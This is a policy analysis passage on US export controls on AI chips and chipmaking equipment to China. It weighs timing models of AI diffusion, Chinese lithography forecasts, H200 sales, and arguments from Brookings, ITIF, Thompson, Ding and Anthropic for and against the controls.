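American policy and Chinese production are separate variables in the table, but the policy may affect production. If strict controls cause Chinese production to expand quickly and looser ones would keep it slow, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a much larger lead in 2027 than looser controls would.

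## How does the assumed speed of diffusion change the value of a control?

An export control is most useful if it keeps a rival short of chips during the years when countries are turning AI into economic or military strength. If that process takes forty years, a ten-year shortage can cover at most a quarter of it. If it takes three years, the same shortage could cover all of it or none of it, depending on when AI's gains begin. Faster diffusion can therefore make a control much more valuable, but it also makes that value depend much more on timing.

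ICLE compares the date when AI becomes transformative with the date when China can make enough advanced chips for itself. If transformative AI comes first, controls could limit how much AI China can run when it matters most. If Chinese chips come first, controls may mainly have cost American companies sales. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out the delay between the arrival of a capability and the advantage it brings. For electricity in American factories, that delay was about 40 years.

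### A simple timing model

The effect of timing is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are an illustration, not a forecast. They combine four quantities:

- *b* is the year in which the control begins to cause shortages.
- *s* is the year in which the rival's substitutes become good and plentiful enough to end them.
- *a* is the year in which an AI capability arrives.
- *d* is the number of years the capability then takes to become an economic or military advantage.

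The advantage develops between *a* and *a + d*, and the control binds between *b* and *s*. To find the share of the development period that the control covers, count the years in which the two periods overlap and divide by *d*:

share = (the earlier of *a + d* and *s*, minus the later of *a* and *b*) ÷ *d*

If the result is negative, the periods don't overlap and the share is zero.

Suppose export controls cause chip shortages in China from 2024 to 2034. The start date is 2024 because Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 until late 2023, and DeepSeek's founder complained about the bans in 2024. The end date is a round guess. If the capability arrived with ChatGPT in 2022 and takes 20 years to become an advantage, the relevant period is 2022 to 2042. The control covers ten of those 20 years, or 50 percent.

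The slow case in the table follows Ding and Dafoe's illustration, with a start in 2012 and electricity's 40-year lag. The fast case takes three years and starts in 2027, the end of the range that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested for "super powerful AI". The last row moves the fast case to 2032.

| Case | Advantage develops | Share covered if substitutes suffice in 2030 | In 2034 | In 2038 |
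|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2012–2052 | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Middle | 2022–2042 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Fast, arriving in 2027 | 2027–2030 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fast, arriving in 2032 | 2032–2035 | 0% | 67% | 100% |

A control may itself lead China to develop substitutes sooner. Rhodium Group wrote in February 2025 that American policy seemed to have accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside. If the control brings the end of the shortage forward from 2034 to 2030, its coverage falls by two fifths in the slow and middle cases. Its coverage doesn't change if fast AI arrives in 2027, but falls to zero if fast AI arrives in 2032.

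People who talk about "short timelines" often conflate the claim that powerful AI will arrive soon with the claim that it will change the world quickly once it does. The two fast cases differ only in the arrival date, yet they lead to opposite conclusions if substitution happens in 2030. When diffusion is slow enough for the control to begin and end within it, the share of diffusion that the control covers is the length of the control divided by the length of diffusion, so the arrival date doesn't affect it.

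This gives a government that expects fast AI in the 2030s a reason to delay a control. If Chinese substitution stays on course for 2034, a control that binds from 2032 would cover two of the three years that matter, while an earlier control that had brought substitution forward to 2030 would cover none. But waiting is risky because controls take time to bind. The October 2022 rule took more than a year on the dates used here, so officials would have to act well before the capability arrived, when they would be least sure it was coming. News of a control can also leak. According to Rhodium Group, the press reported the planned restrictions on high-bandwidth memory six months before they took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. And China was pursuing its own chips long before the AI controls, so delaying a control might not keep substitution at 2034.

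### When might Chinese chips suffice?

Many forecasts of when China will be able to replace American chips depend on lithography machines. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use the history of the Dutch company ASML as a baseline. They expect Chinese immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to be in large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. These older machines can make chips of the generation TSMC introduced in 2018. They expect Chinese extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the most advanced chips require, to follow in the late 2030s.

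Low and colleagues forecast commercial use because a working prototype can be many years from a useful product. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin commercial production with them until 2019. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Chinese engineers, however, know which of ASML's approaches worked, and they have extensive state support. Low and colleagues therefore treat their dates as a starting point that such considerations could move earlier or later.

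Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects a much earlier date. In September 2026 he told a podcast that China would have advanced lithography by 2030, a forecast that also suits his case for selling chips to China now. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* suggests he may be too optimistic, since the country's leading toolmaker can mass-produce only machines for much older chips. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes a July report that China had begun making immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year. The report came out a month after the forecast by Low and colleagues and is a reason to expect immersion machines somewhat earlier than their baseline, though five machines are far from large-scale use.

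Chinese chips could suffice for some purposes well before they match Nvidia's. A bank that wants a chatbot for its staff can use slower chips if it has enough of them. A laboratory that wants to train the world's best AI model has to keep up with American laboratories whose chips improve every year. The chip shortage could therefore end in 2030 for the bank but not until 2038 for the laboratory.

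When the shortage starts also depends on what the chips are used for. CSIS estimated that China could already pool smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips to assemble about 100,000 in one place, enough to match the largest American training runs of the time. It expected pooling to become inadequate as training runs grew to millions of chips. If so, controls began to hurt ordinary users of AI years before they seriously limited China's best-funded laboratory. If the shortage for that laboratory lasts from 2028 to 2034, the control covers 67 percent of the fast case that starts in 2027, instead of 100 percent.

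Export controls can shorten or prolong China's dependence on foreign chips, depending on which goods they cover. Refusing to sell chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while refusing to sell chipmaking equipment makes it harder for them to serve those customers. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom ICLE cites, would therefore tighten controls on equipment and drop those on finished chips. That combination makes most sense if AI's main effects are at least a decade away, because it eases China's chip shortage now in order to keep China dependent for longer.

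Even equipment controls might speed up substitution. The United States made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories, but Japan and the Netherlands let their companies keep servicing machines there. According to Rhodium Group, those companies argue that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on the machines would take over and reduce China's dependence sooner. But the companies make money from the servicing, and while it continues, Chinese factories can keep improving. The Financial Times reported that SMIC had raised the proportion of working AI chips on Huawei's production line from 20 to 40 percent in a year.

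### How soon does a new control take effect?

One sceptical argument is that chip policy doesn't matter much whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. If AI transforms the world within a few years, it is too late to change who makes the chips, because factories take too long to build. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and needed about five years to start production. If AI spreads over decades, it will reach every large economy, and the countries that use it best will gain most, wherever the chips come from.

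If AI spreads quickly, that is a good argument against relying on new factories but a weaker one against controls on finished chips. A company typically needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install a large batch of chips and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them. Refusing an export licence can therefore affect a rival's AI models within roughly one to two and a half years, and the number of users it serves even sooner.

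Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect than controls on finished chips. The Netherlands first withheld an EUV machine from SMIC in 2019, and the effect on Chinese chip production was visible by about 2023. On a similar schedule, equipment restrictions imposed in 2025 would reduce chip output in the late 2020s and affect AI models from around 2030. The delay for controls on memory and chip-design software is probably between the two.

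In the timing model, a new equipment control that starts to limit Chinese production in 2030 comes too late for the fast case, which starts in 2027 and is over by 2030. The same control could cover all of the case that starts in 2032, provided Chinese substitutes remain inadequate until 2035. This timing problem applies only to new controls, because earlier ones already limit what China can make. Lifting those now could still change a contest decided by 2030 if China can buy and install the machines in time.

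The slow-AI argument is right that using chips well matters more than making them, but owning chips also affects use. If two countries had equally good AI models, the one with ten times as much compute could run roughly ten times as many copies. Chinese companies can get around this by renting chips abroad, but only while Washington allows it, and the November 2026 rule shows how quickly that can change.

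### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation gives every year the same weight, but the gains from electricity and computers came mostly at the end. A control that ends before the large gains arrive is therefore worth even less than the table shows. If a year's weight instead grows in proportion to the time since the capability arrived, so that the twentieth year counts twice as much as the tenth, the middle case with substitution in 2034 falls from 50 to 35 percent and the slow case from 25 to 21 percent. With substitution in 2030, the middle case falls from 30 to 15 percent.

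A chip shortage in the early years could also matter more than it seems to. A Chinese company that cannot get enough chips in 2026 may put off the trial and error it needs to learn to use AI. It could then still be behind several years after the shortage ends, as British factories were still behind American ones after electrifying.

The percentages also measure how long a shortage lasts but not how severe it is, so a year in which China has a tenth of America's compute counts the same as a year in which it has half. A full measure would include the size of the gap, the amount of smuggling, and what the control costs American companies and their allies.

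How severe a control is depends partly on whether it restricts training or inference. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by ICLE, thinks that if the controls work, much of their effect will be to reduce how much AI China can run. That reduction matters most while companies and armed forces are adopting AI widely. A Chinese laboratory might train a model that matches an American one on schedule, while its customers wait for enough chips to run it.

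The calculation also uses one arrival date for both countries, so it ignores the imitation lag, which is the delay in copying a model. On the illustrative growth rates used earlier, a sixfold gap in compute puts China about nine months behind. That is a quarter of the time a capability takes to become an advantage if the process takes three years, but less than 2 percent if it takes forty. The same lag can therefore be very important or almost irrelevant, even before counting any effect of the compute shortage on adoption.

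Finally, AI could speed up both adoption, which would make a control more valuable while it lasts, and substitution, which would end its effect sooner. If AI agents do half the work of adapting companies, adoption in the middle case might take ten years instead of twenty, and the control would cover 80 percent of that period. But if AI also helps Chinese engineers design chips and improve factories, so that substitutes are good enough in 2030, the share falls to 60 percent.

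### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The timing model varies only dates. In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, also vary what kind of technology AI turns out to be and how China behaves. The text is also available as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

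They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself, or will level off for a long time with uneven abilities. They also ask whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best AI or concentrating on using and imitating it. The possible answers combine to give eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Advice that bears on export controls |
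|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls as far as the government can enforce them |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect chips, model weights and talent, and share access selectively with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Chip controls are useless if China has its own chips, but may otherwise buy time |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences, or try to block others |
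| 5 | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Keep controls that slow China, without obstructing American sales elsewhere |
| 6 | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Welcome partners but keep critical parts of the technology at home |
| 7 | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Expect less from controls, which may even hurt American efforts to spread AI abroad |
| 8 | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Get American and allied systems into wide use, as in the contest over 5G networks |

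In the worlds where China is racing, their advice on controls depends more on how easy copying is than on superintelligence. They favour controls in both worlds where copying is hard, but doubt them in both where it is easy. Superintelligence mostly raises the stakes. In world 1 they would consider mobilising government and industry on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In world 5 they would settle for steady research spending and long-term industrial policy.

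China can copy American models within months but cannot yet copy the chips, so it is unclear which kind of world the present one is. Sullivan and Feldman recognise that software may be easy to reproduce even when the hardware and skilled people behind it are not. A government that looked only at how closely Chinese models follow American ones might wrongly conclude that chip controls had lost their purpose. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* makes a similar distinction between a world of fast copying and a "bottlenecked" one. It argues that diffusion is central in both, but that the advantage goes to whoever integrates AI best when copying is fast, and to whoever controls access when there are bottlenecks.

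The eight worlds don't specify when superintelligence arrives. If copying is hard and China is racing, world 1 includes arrival in either 2028 or 2045. But a chip control that stops constraining China in 2034 could cover the whole decisive period if superintelligence arrives in 2028, and none of it if it arrives in 2045. Strict controls in the 2020s might even help China prepare for 2045 by speeding up the development of its chip industry.

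The framework also leaves out how long adoption takes. Even if AI progress levelled off tomorrow, companies could still need five years or forty years to make full use of what already exists. The framework treats substitution mainly as one reason copying might be easy, so it doesn't show how a control could change the scenario it was designed for. Sullivan and Feldman do accept that policy can make catching up easier or harder, and that China's decision to race will depend partly on what it sees.

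They want officials to choose the world they think most likely, protect against the most dangerous ones, and check whether they could reverse each policy if they were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that another world was becoming more likely. This is sensible advice, but chip policy is hard to reverse in either direction. Washington can lift a control in a day, but it can't undo the factories that China built in response or recall chips already sold. A new equipment control can also take five years to affect AI models, so officials who wait for clear signs of superintelligence may act too late for the control to matter.

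### Control, diffusion and leverage

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) starts from the strategies that people in Washington already favour and draws on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and researchers. It is mainly about countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and India, which buy American technology but are not close American allies. Its arguments are still relevant to China, because selling to these countries affects who else gets the chips and whether Chinese suppliers can win customers there.

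Under a strategy of control, the United States would keep advanced chips, large data centres and the weights of the best AI models within a small group of allies. Supporters of this strategy often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years. They worry that a government hosting a data centre could steal a model, or seize the data centre if it thought a breakthrough was near. Winter-Levy compares such a seizure to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. Some supporters also fear that if more countries joined the AI race, everyone would have less time for safety testing.

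Supporters of a diffusion strategy want to sell American AI widely and quickly. They tend to expect gradual change, and some cite Ding and Dafoe's work on general-purpose technologies. Switching is expensive for a company that has built its business on one cloud service, so the first supplier in a country may keep the market for years. Supporters also point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which they say mainly shrank British firms' market and helped foreign competitors.

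Under a strategy of leverage, the United States would trade access to chips for concessions. It might ask a buyer to protect its data centres against theft, report AI accidents, stop using Huawei equipment or support an unrelated diplomatic plan. The AI Diffusion Framework, announced a month after the paper, combined leverage with control through its quotas and security conditions.

Bargaining takes time, and Washington's leverage shrinks as Chinese chip production grows. Microsoft complained about how long it waited for licences for its partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei technology. Washington has about seven years to bargain if Chinese chips suffice for such buyers in 2034, but about three if they suffice in 2030. A two-year negotiation would use up most of the shorter period.

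Winter-Levy covers the timing of breakthroughs, the slow spread of general-purpose technologies and the growth of Chinese chip production, but doesn't estimate how long any of them will take. Apart from the danger of theft, the paper contains little about the imitation lag. Advocates of control often take for granted that whoever gets a breakthrough first can use it quickly, which leaves out the adoption lag. Advocates of diffusion give little weight to the arrival date, but an American company's market share in 2040 would be of little help if a decisive capability arrived in 2027.

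The case for leverage leaves out how soon the buyer expects to need the chips. A government has good reason to accept almost any American terms if it expects decisive gains from AI within three years, but it can refuse them and wait for Chinese chips if it thinks the gains will take decades. The concessions Washington can get therefore depend at least as much on how fast the Saudi or Emirati government expects AI to spread as on Washington's own forecast.

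## What is the case for and against chip controls if AI spreads slowly?

If AI takes decades to change economies and armies, the case for banning sales of finished chips to China is fairly weak, because China will probably make good enough chips of its own before most of the gains arrive. The case for limiting chipmaking equipment is stronger, since China may need until the late 2030s to replace the most advanced machines. The main alternative to a ban is to sell China chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. The US government tried something close to this with Nvidia's H200 in 2026, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out.

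### The case against controls

Opponents of chip controls point out that electricity and computers brought their largest gains decades after people could first buy them. If AI does the same, they argue, China's use of AI in the 2040s will matter far more than the chips it can buy in 2026.

By then, the argument continues, China will have its own chips, and the controls will have helped it get them. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by ICLE, says the United States is sowing "the seeds for competition" in an industry it dominates. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks the restrictions will let China win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term". Chip companies improve partly through sales, because customers pay for the next design, report faults and write software for the product. When the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips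 in China, Huawei gained customers who would have preferred Nvidia. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, the Harvard researcher says Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for AI chips rose from less than 10 percent before the 2022 controls to nearly 50 percent three years later. He also thinks the controls have slowed China's leading AI laboratories.

American companies meanwhile lose sales that would help fund research. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a spring 2025 paper from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that the US market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the decision to stop H20 sales that April. ITIF adds that sudden rule changes push customers in other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes much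 the same case, though his company would earn billions of dollars from the policy he recommends. He told a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The last step in the argument is that the United States would have gained more power by using AI well at home. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the AI race is increasingly about who gets models into use faster and more effectively. Chen suggests retraining workers, using government purchasing to bring AI into factories and public services, and supporting robotics start-ups. These may be good ideas, but Washington can pursue them while it restricts chips, because refusing export licences doesn't take money away from them. Adoption at home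 is therefore a reason to drop controls only if the controls slow adoption, for example by shrinking the research that makes American AI better and cheaper.

So far the lost sales look bearable. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. But SemiAnalysis, also cited by ICLE, found that American toolmakers replaced lost Chinese sales within a few quarters and that their first two years under the controls were among their best ever. Loopholes that let them keep selling to China probably helped.

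Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At that rate, sales would be just under $10 billion a year. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Chinese sales would matter more to Nvidia if the boom elsewhere ended, and they would have been larger without US and Chinese restrictions.

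Over twenty years, though, Huawei's gains could matter more than Nvidia's losses. Nvidia can replace its Chinese customers with American ones, while Huawei might never have won those Chinese customers in an open market.

### What Jeffrey Ding has said about export controls

Opponents of controls often draw on Ding's work on the slow spread of technology, but his own comments on the controls are mixed. In October 2023, just after Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, Ding called the chip an impressive breakthrough but said that American sanctions on China's chip industry had "still been very effective" (Asia Experts Forum, *Jeffrey Ding on Assessing the Implications of Huawei's 7-nm Chip*, 2023). In December 2024 he told EIG that several things had held back Chinese language models, including limited access to advanced chips, censorship and a shortage of good Chinese-language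 data.

Ding described a drawback of chip controls in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025). Controls on Nvidia's chips, he said, "create an opportunity for Huawei because they eliminate its biggest competitor in China". He expected Huawei to struggle at first, because its earlier chips had fallen short of its claims and developers preferred Nvidia's CUDA software. But customers with no alternative would still buy from Huawei, which could reinvest the money in better technology. He worried that Nvidia's dominance would eventually fade.

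These views are compatible, because controls can hold back China's chipmaking and its AI models for years while also giving Huawei a protected market. None of these remarks is a recommendation to keep or lift the controls. Ding also told EIG that openness to trade is crucial, because even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity advances from abroad. He was explaining how countries absorb new technology in general, and someone could agree with him and still support a ban on particular chips.

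### The Brookings argument without its plateau

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argued that AI progress had reached a plateau and that making models larger seemed to have "hit a wall". It argued that there was little reason for the strictest possible controls with no clear path to superintelligence.

Progress during 2026 has made that premise out of date. Lee and Thompson note that by November, leading laboratories were using unreleased models to solve Millennium Problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. But faster progress in laboratories doesn't guarantee faster adoption, so it doesn't answer the rest of the Brookings case.

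Brookings warned that controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market. But by November 2026, Beijing was blocking hundreds of thousands of American chips that Washington was willing to let China buy. Ending the American ban would therefore not have been enough to win back the market.

Brookings also expected increasingly capable Chinese chips to replace American ones. Chinese chips have gained market share, but Chinese customers still want Nvidia's. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Good substitutes would have kept the price down. Alan Estevez, who ran the US export-control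 bureau under President Biden, says in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that Chinese companies have to link together more chips of lower quality, with worse software, which costs more and uses more electricity.

People disagree about whether anyone in China has trained a leading model on Chinese chips alone. Brookings says Zhipu did so with its GLM-5 model, and Chen says DeepSeek trained its V4 without Nvidia hardware. But The Wire China mentions reports that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips, and Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, has said no Chinese model was ever trained on Chinese chips. The companies have reasons to hide any use of banned chips, and Buchanan helped make the policy he is defending.

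Finally, Brookings thought the controls had limited effect because DeepSeek and Alibaba had built capable models that became popular abroad. Those models show that the imitation lag is short. But if AI spreads slowly, it matters more how much AI Chinese businesses can run. A model's popularity abroad is weak evidence of that, because a foreign company that downloads an Alibaba model runs it on its own chips.

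### The case for controls

Supporters of controls can accept that AI will spread slowly and still want to limit China's compute. Explaining Dario Amodei's views on a podcast, Patel said that to some extent training a model "does effectively nothing", because the economic and military gains come from running it, which takes a great deal of compute. Amodei expects powerful AI soon, but the point also applies if adoption is slow. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) likewise counts the ability to deploy AI at scale among the main advantages of having more compute. If factories, clinics and tax offices all depend on AI in 2040, a country with several times as many chips as its rival could automate more of their work or give them better models.

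Better training methods may make a chip shortage less harmful. Egan cites research showing that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, a 64-fold fall in four years. Chatham House thinks such improvements will keep chips from being a permanent chokepoint. Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* adds that China's strategy depends on models one tier below the best, and that export controls do much less to block these.

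But American companies get the same savings and can use them for better models or more agents, so the gap in compute remains. Whether the gap matters depends on the task. A bank whose chatbot already answers customers well gains little from ten times as much compute, while a drug company might use it to test ten times as many ideas.

Chinese chips will probably suffice for inference sooner than for training, which is a harder problem for this case. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Thompson explains that inference often depends less on a chip's processing speed than on how quickly it can read from memory. Chinese manufacturers can increase memory speed without better lithography machines. China is also good at building power stations, so it can run more of its less efficient chips. A ban on finished processors could therefore stop limiting the everyday use of AI well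 before most of the gains from that use arrive. Controls on memory and the equipment to make it would stay effective longer.

The military case for controls rests on Ding and Dafoe's industrial dependency hypothesis, that armed forces get more from a general-purpose technology if they have a strong civilian industry behind them. ITIF would keep advanced chips from the Chinese military while selling to the rest of the market, and the Cairo Review points out that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few military links. Neither is very reassuring if the hypothesis is right, because the army could later hire engineers and buy software from companies that developed their skills using Nvidia chips, even if it never used the chips itself.

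The same hypothesis can count against a chip ban. A ban that gives Huawei guaranteed customers strengthens one part of China's industrial base while weakening another, the companies that use AI. Equipment controls have less of this drawback because they make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers, but they still give Chinese toolmakers a protected market.

That is partly why several critics of chip bans want strict limits on equipment. ITIF writes that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Thompson wants to close the loopholes in the equipment rules, although he accepts that this could eventually create Chinese competitors to Western toolmakers. New equipment controls take years to affect the supply of chips, but that delay matters less if AI spreads slowly.

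An equipment control would also need to last a long time and keep the support of allies whose companies lose sales. ASML made 29 percent of its sales in China in 2023. CoCom lasted 44 years, but its members had much less trade at stake.

### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang has argued that the United States is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none, according to Phenomenal World (2025). On this view, every program a Chinese developer writes for CUDA makes switching to Huawei harder, and Huawei loses the revenue and customer feedback it needs to improve.

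Thompson also wants to prevent a war. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and the controls have left China with less to lose if an invasion destroyed the factories. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei manufacture at TSMC again. He admits this would "unleash China in terms of AI", and in a later note on Stratechery he wrote that ending the chip ban "might be a mistake". He also assumes that dependence on imported chips would weigh heavily in China's decision about Taiwan, which nobody outside the Chinese leadership can confirm.

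Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, ridiculed the dependence argument before a House committee in April 2026. He said nobody in 1962 would have sold rockets to the Soviets in the hope of getting them "addicted" to American space technology. His comparison illustrates why selling militarily useful goods to a rival is risky. It is less helpful for judging whether dependence would develop, because the Soviet Union had no large commercial industry to build products around American rockets.

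The H200 provides better evidence. After Washington began considering licences in January 2026, it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing was less willing. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July it was considering letting companies buy about 200,000 of the chips, less than half of what they had asked for. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200s for training and prioritise Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

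By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, a tenth of that allowance. About 600,000, three times Huawei's expected output for 2025, were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia while Huang was briefly away, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China.

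Chinese companies behaved much as Huang's argument would predict. They asked for more H200s than their government would allow, and some obtained small quantities through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, the cards will keep many Chinese developers on its software even with the H200 banned. The United States may therefore be able to preserve some Chinese dependence on Nvidia without allowing the company to sell its better chips there.

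But the Chinese government prevented the dependence from deepening. Its preference for Chinese chips in inference especially weakens Huang's case, because inference is likely to be the larger market if AI spreads through the whole economy. Under this policy, Huawei gets much of that market while Nvidia fills the gaps in training. In April 2026 DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei's chips, six days after Huang had warned that this would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States, according to SCMP's *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice*.

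Beijing's refusal to import chips during a shortage makes most sense if its leaders expect a long contest. If they expected AI to decide the contest by 2030, they would probably have taken all 600,000 chips. But they may have been bargaining for better chips, so the refusal is only weak evidence of how long they expect the contest to last.

### Would Beijing seek self-reliance anyway?

Lee and Thompson report that several Chinese analysts told them Beijing does not want its companies to rely on American chips at all. They use this to argue for selling, because a ban would speed up the search for replacements. But Beijing's position also weakens the case for selling, since a government determined to replace American chips can restrict purchases no matter how many Washington offers.

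Chinese subsidies support the view that the goal of chip self-reliance came before the AI chip controls. ITIF lists national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first two came before the 2022 controls, though by 2019 Washington had temporarily cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American components. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (June 2026) says Chinese policymakers still have strong incentives to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain.

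However, Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia, despite Beijing's wishes, because its chips were better. Eight years after the first fund, Chinese suppliers still had less than a tenth of the market for AI chips. Open sales apparently did keep China dependent before 2022. Chinese suppliers' share then grew fivefold in three years, which is hard to explain without the controls.

Lifting the controls would probably not make Chinese companies as reliant on Nvidia as they were before. They now know that Washington can cut them off, as it did with the H20. Even a company that prefers Nvidia has reason to keep a second supplier, and Beijing has a stronger case for making it do so. Selling American chips to China might still slow Huawei down by taking some of its customers, but Beijing can limit how many customers Huawei loses.

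### The contest to supply other countries

If AI spreads slowly, much of the world has yet to choose its suppliers. Di Dongsheng writes in *China's AI Strategy* that countries outside the United States and China could be a decisive battleground, and he wants China to win them over with open-source models and low prices. Chen thinks DeepSeek and Huawei could develop a complete package of chips, models and applications at home and then export it, particularly to poorer countries where price matters most. Each year of practice in a protected Chinese market would improve that package.

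China has much more to offer these countries in models than in chips. A hospital in Kenya can already download a Chinese model, but would probably run it on Nvidia hardware because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for Chinese customers. Controls on chipmaking equipment help American suppliers by keeping Chinese chips scarce. The danger comes later, perhaps in the 2030s, if Huawei has chips to spare and many foreign developers already use Chinese models designed to run on them.

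Egan would restrict chip sales to China and expand them to everyone else. She wants to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, but give partners access to enough compute for less demanding work. She supports the agreements that the Trump administration announced in the Gulf in May 2025, if they include safeguards. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates would let that country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Egan's approach addresses ITIF's complaint about lost foreign customers better than selling to China would, because the Biden administration's quotas on about 120 other countries threatened those sales most directly.

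The two policies are difficult to keep separate because chips sold to Malaysia or Singapore can end up serving Chinese companies. Customers in the five countries that the November 2026 rule added now face some of the delay and uncertainty that the dropped quotas would have caused. Chatham House warns that American unpredictability already gives countries reason to avoid depending on AI systems they don't control. A buyer planning a data centre to last fifteen years may accept a slower chip from a supplier it expects to keep delivering. Huawei cannot yet promise continued supply on a large scale, so Washington still has some years to show that buyers can rely on getting American chips.

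## What is the case for and against chip controls if AI brings decisive gains within a few years?

If AI brings decisive gains by about 2030, the case for chip controls is much stronger than if AI spreads slowly, because China is unlikely to replace American chips in time. But the case still depends on two unproven claims. The first is that a lead in compute will grow into a much longer lead in AI. The second is that the United States could turn that lead into power before China caught up, which is plausible for hacking and for AI research itself, but doubtful for most of what armed forces do.

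### The short-window argument

Anthropic has set out the argument in most detail. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the Commerce Department to keep the three-tier chip rule, which the Trump administration abandoned two weeks later. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It defined this as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and factory tools. It wrote that the first country to develop such AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage".

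Models improve predictably with more compute, so the country with more chips should achieve decisive gains first. Once AI can do AI research, a laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas, so a small lead should grow. Anthropic writes in *2028* (2026), a paper with two scenarios for that year, that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". On this view, China cannot make up its shortage of chips in time. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

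In the scenario Anthropic wants, Washington blocks chip smuggling, closes off China's access to foreign data centres and tightens equipment controls, and American models end up 12 to 24 months ahead. China then does not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models remain a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster than the United States does.

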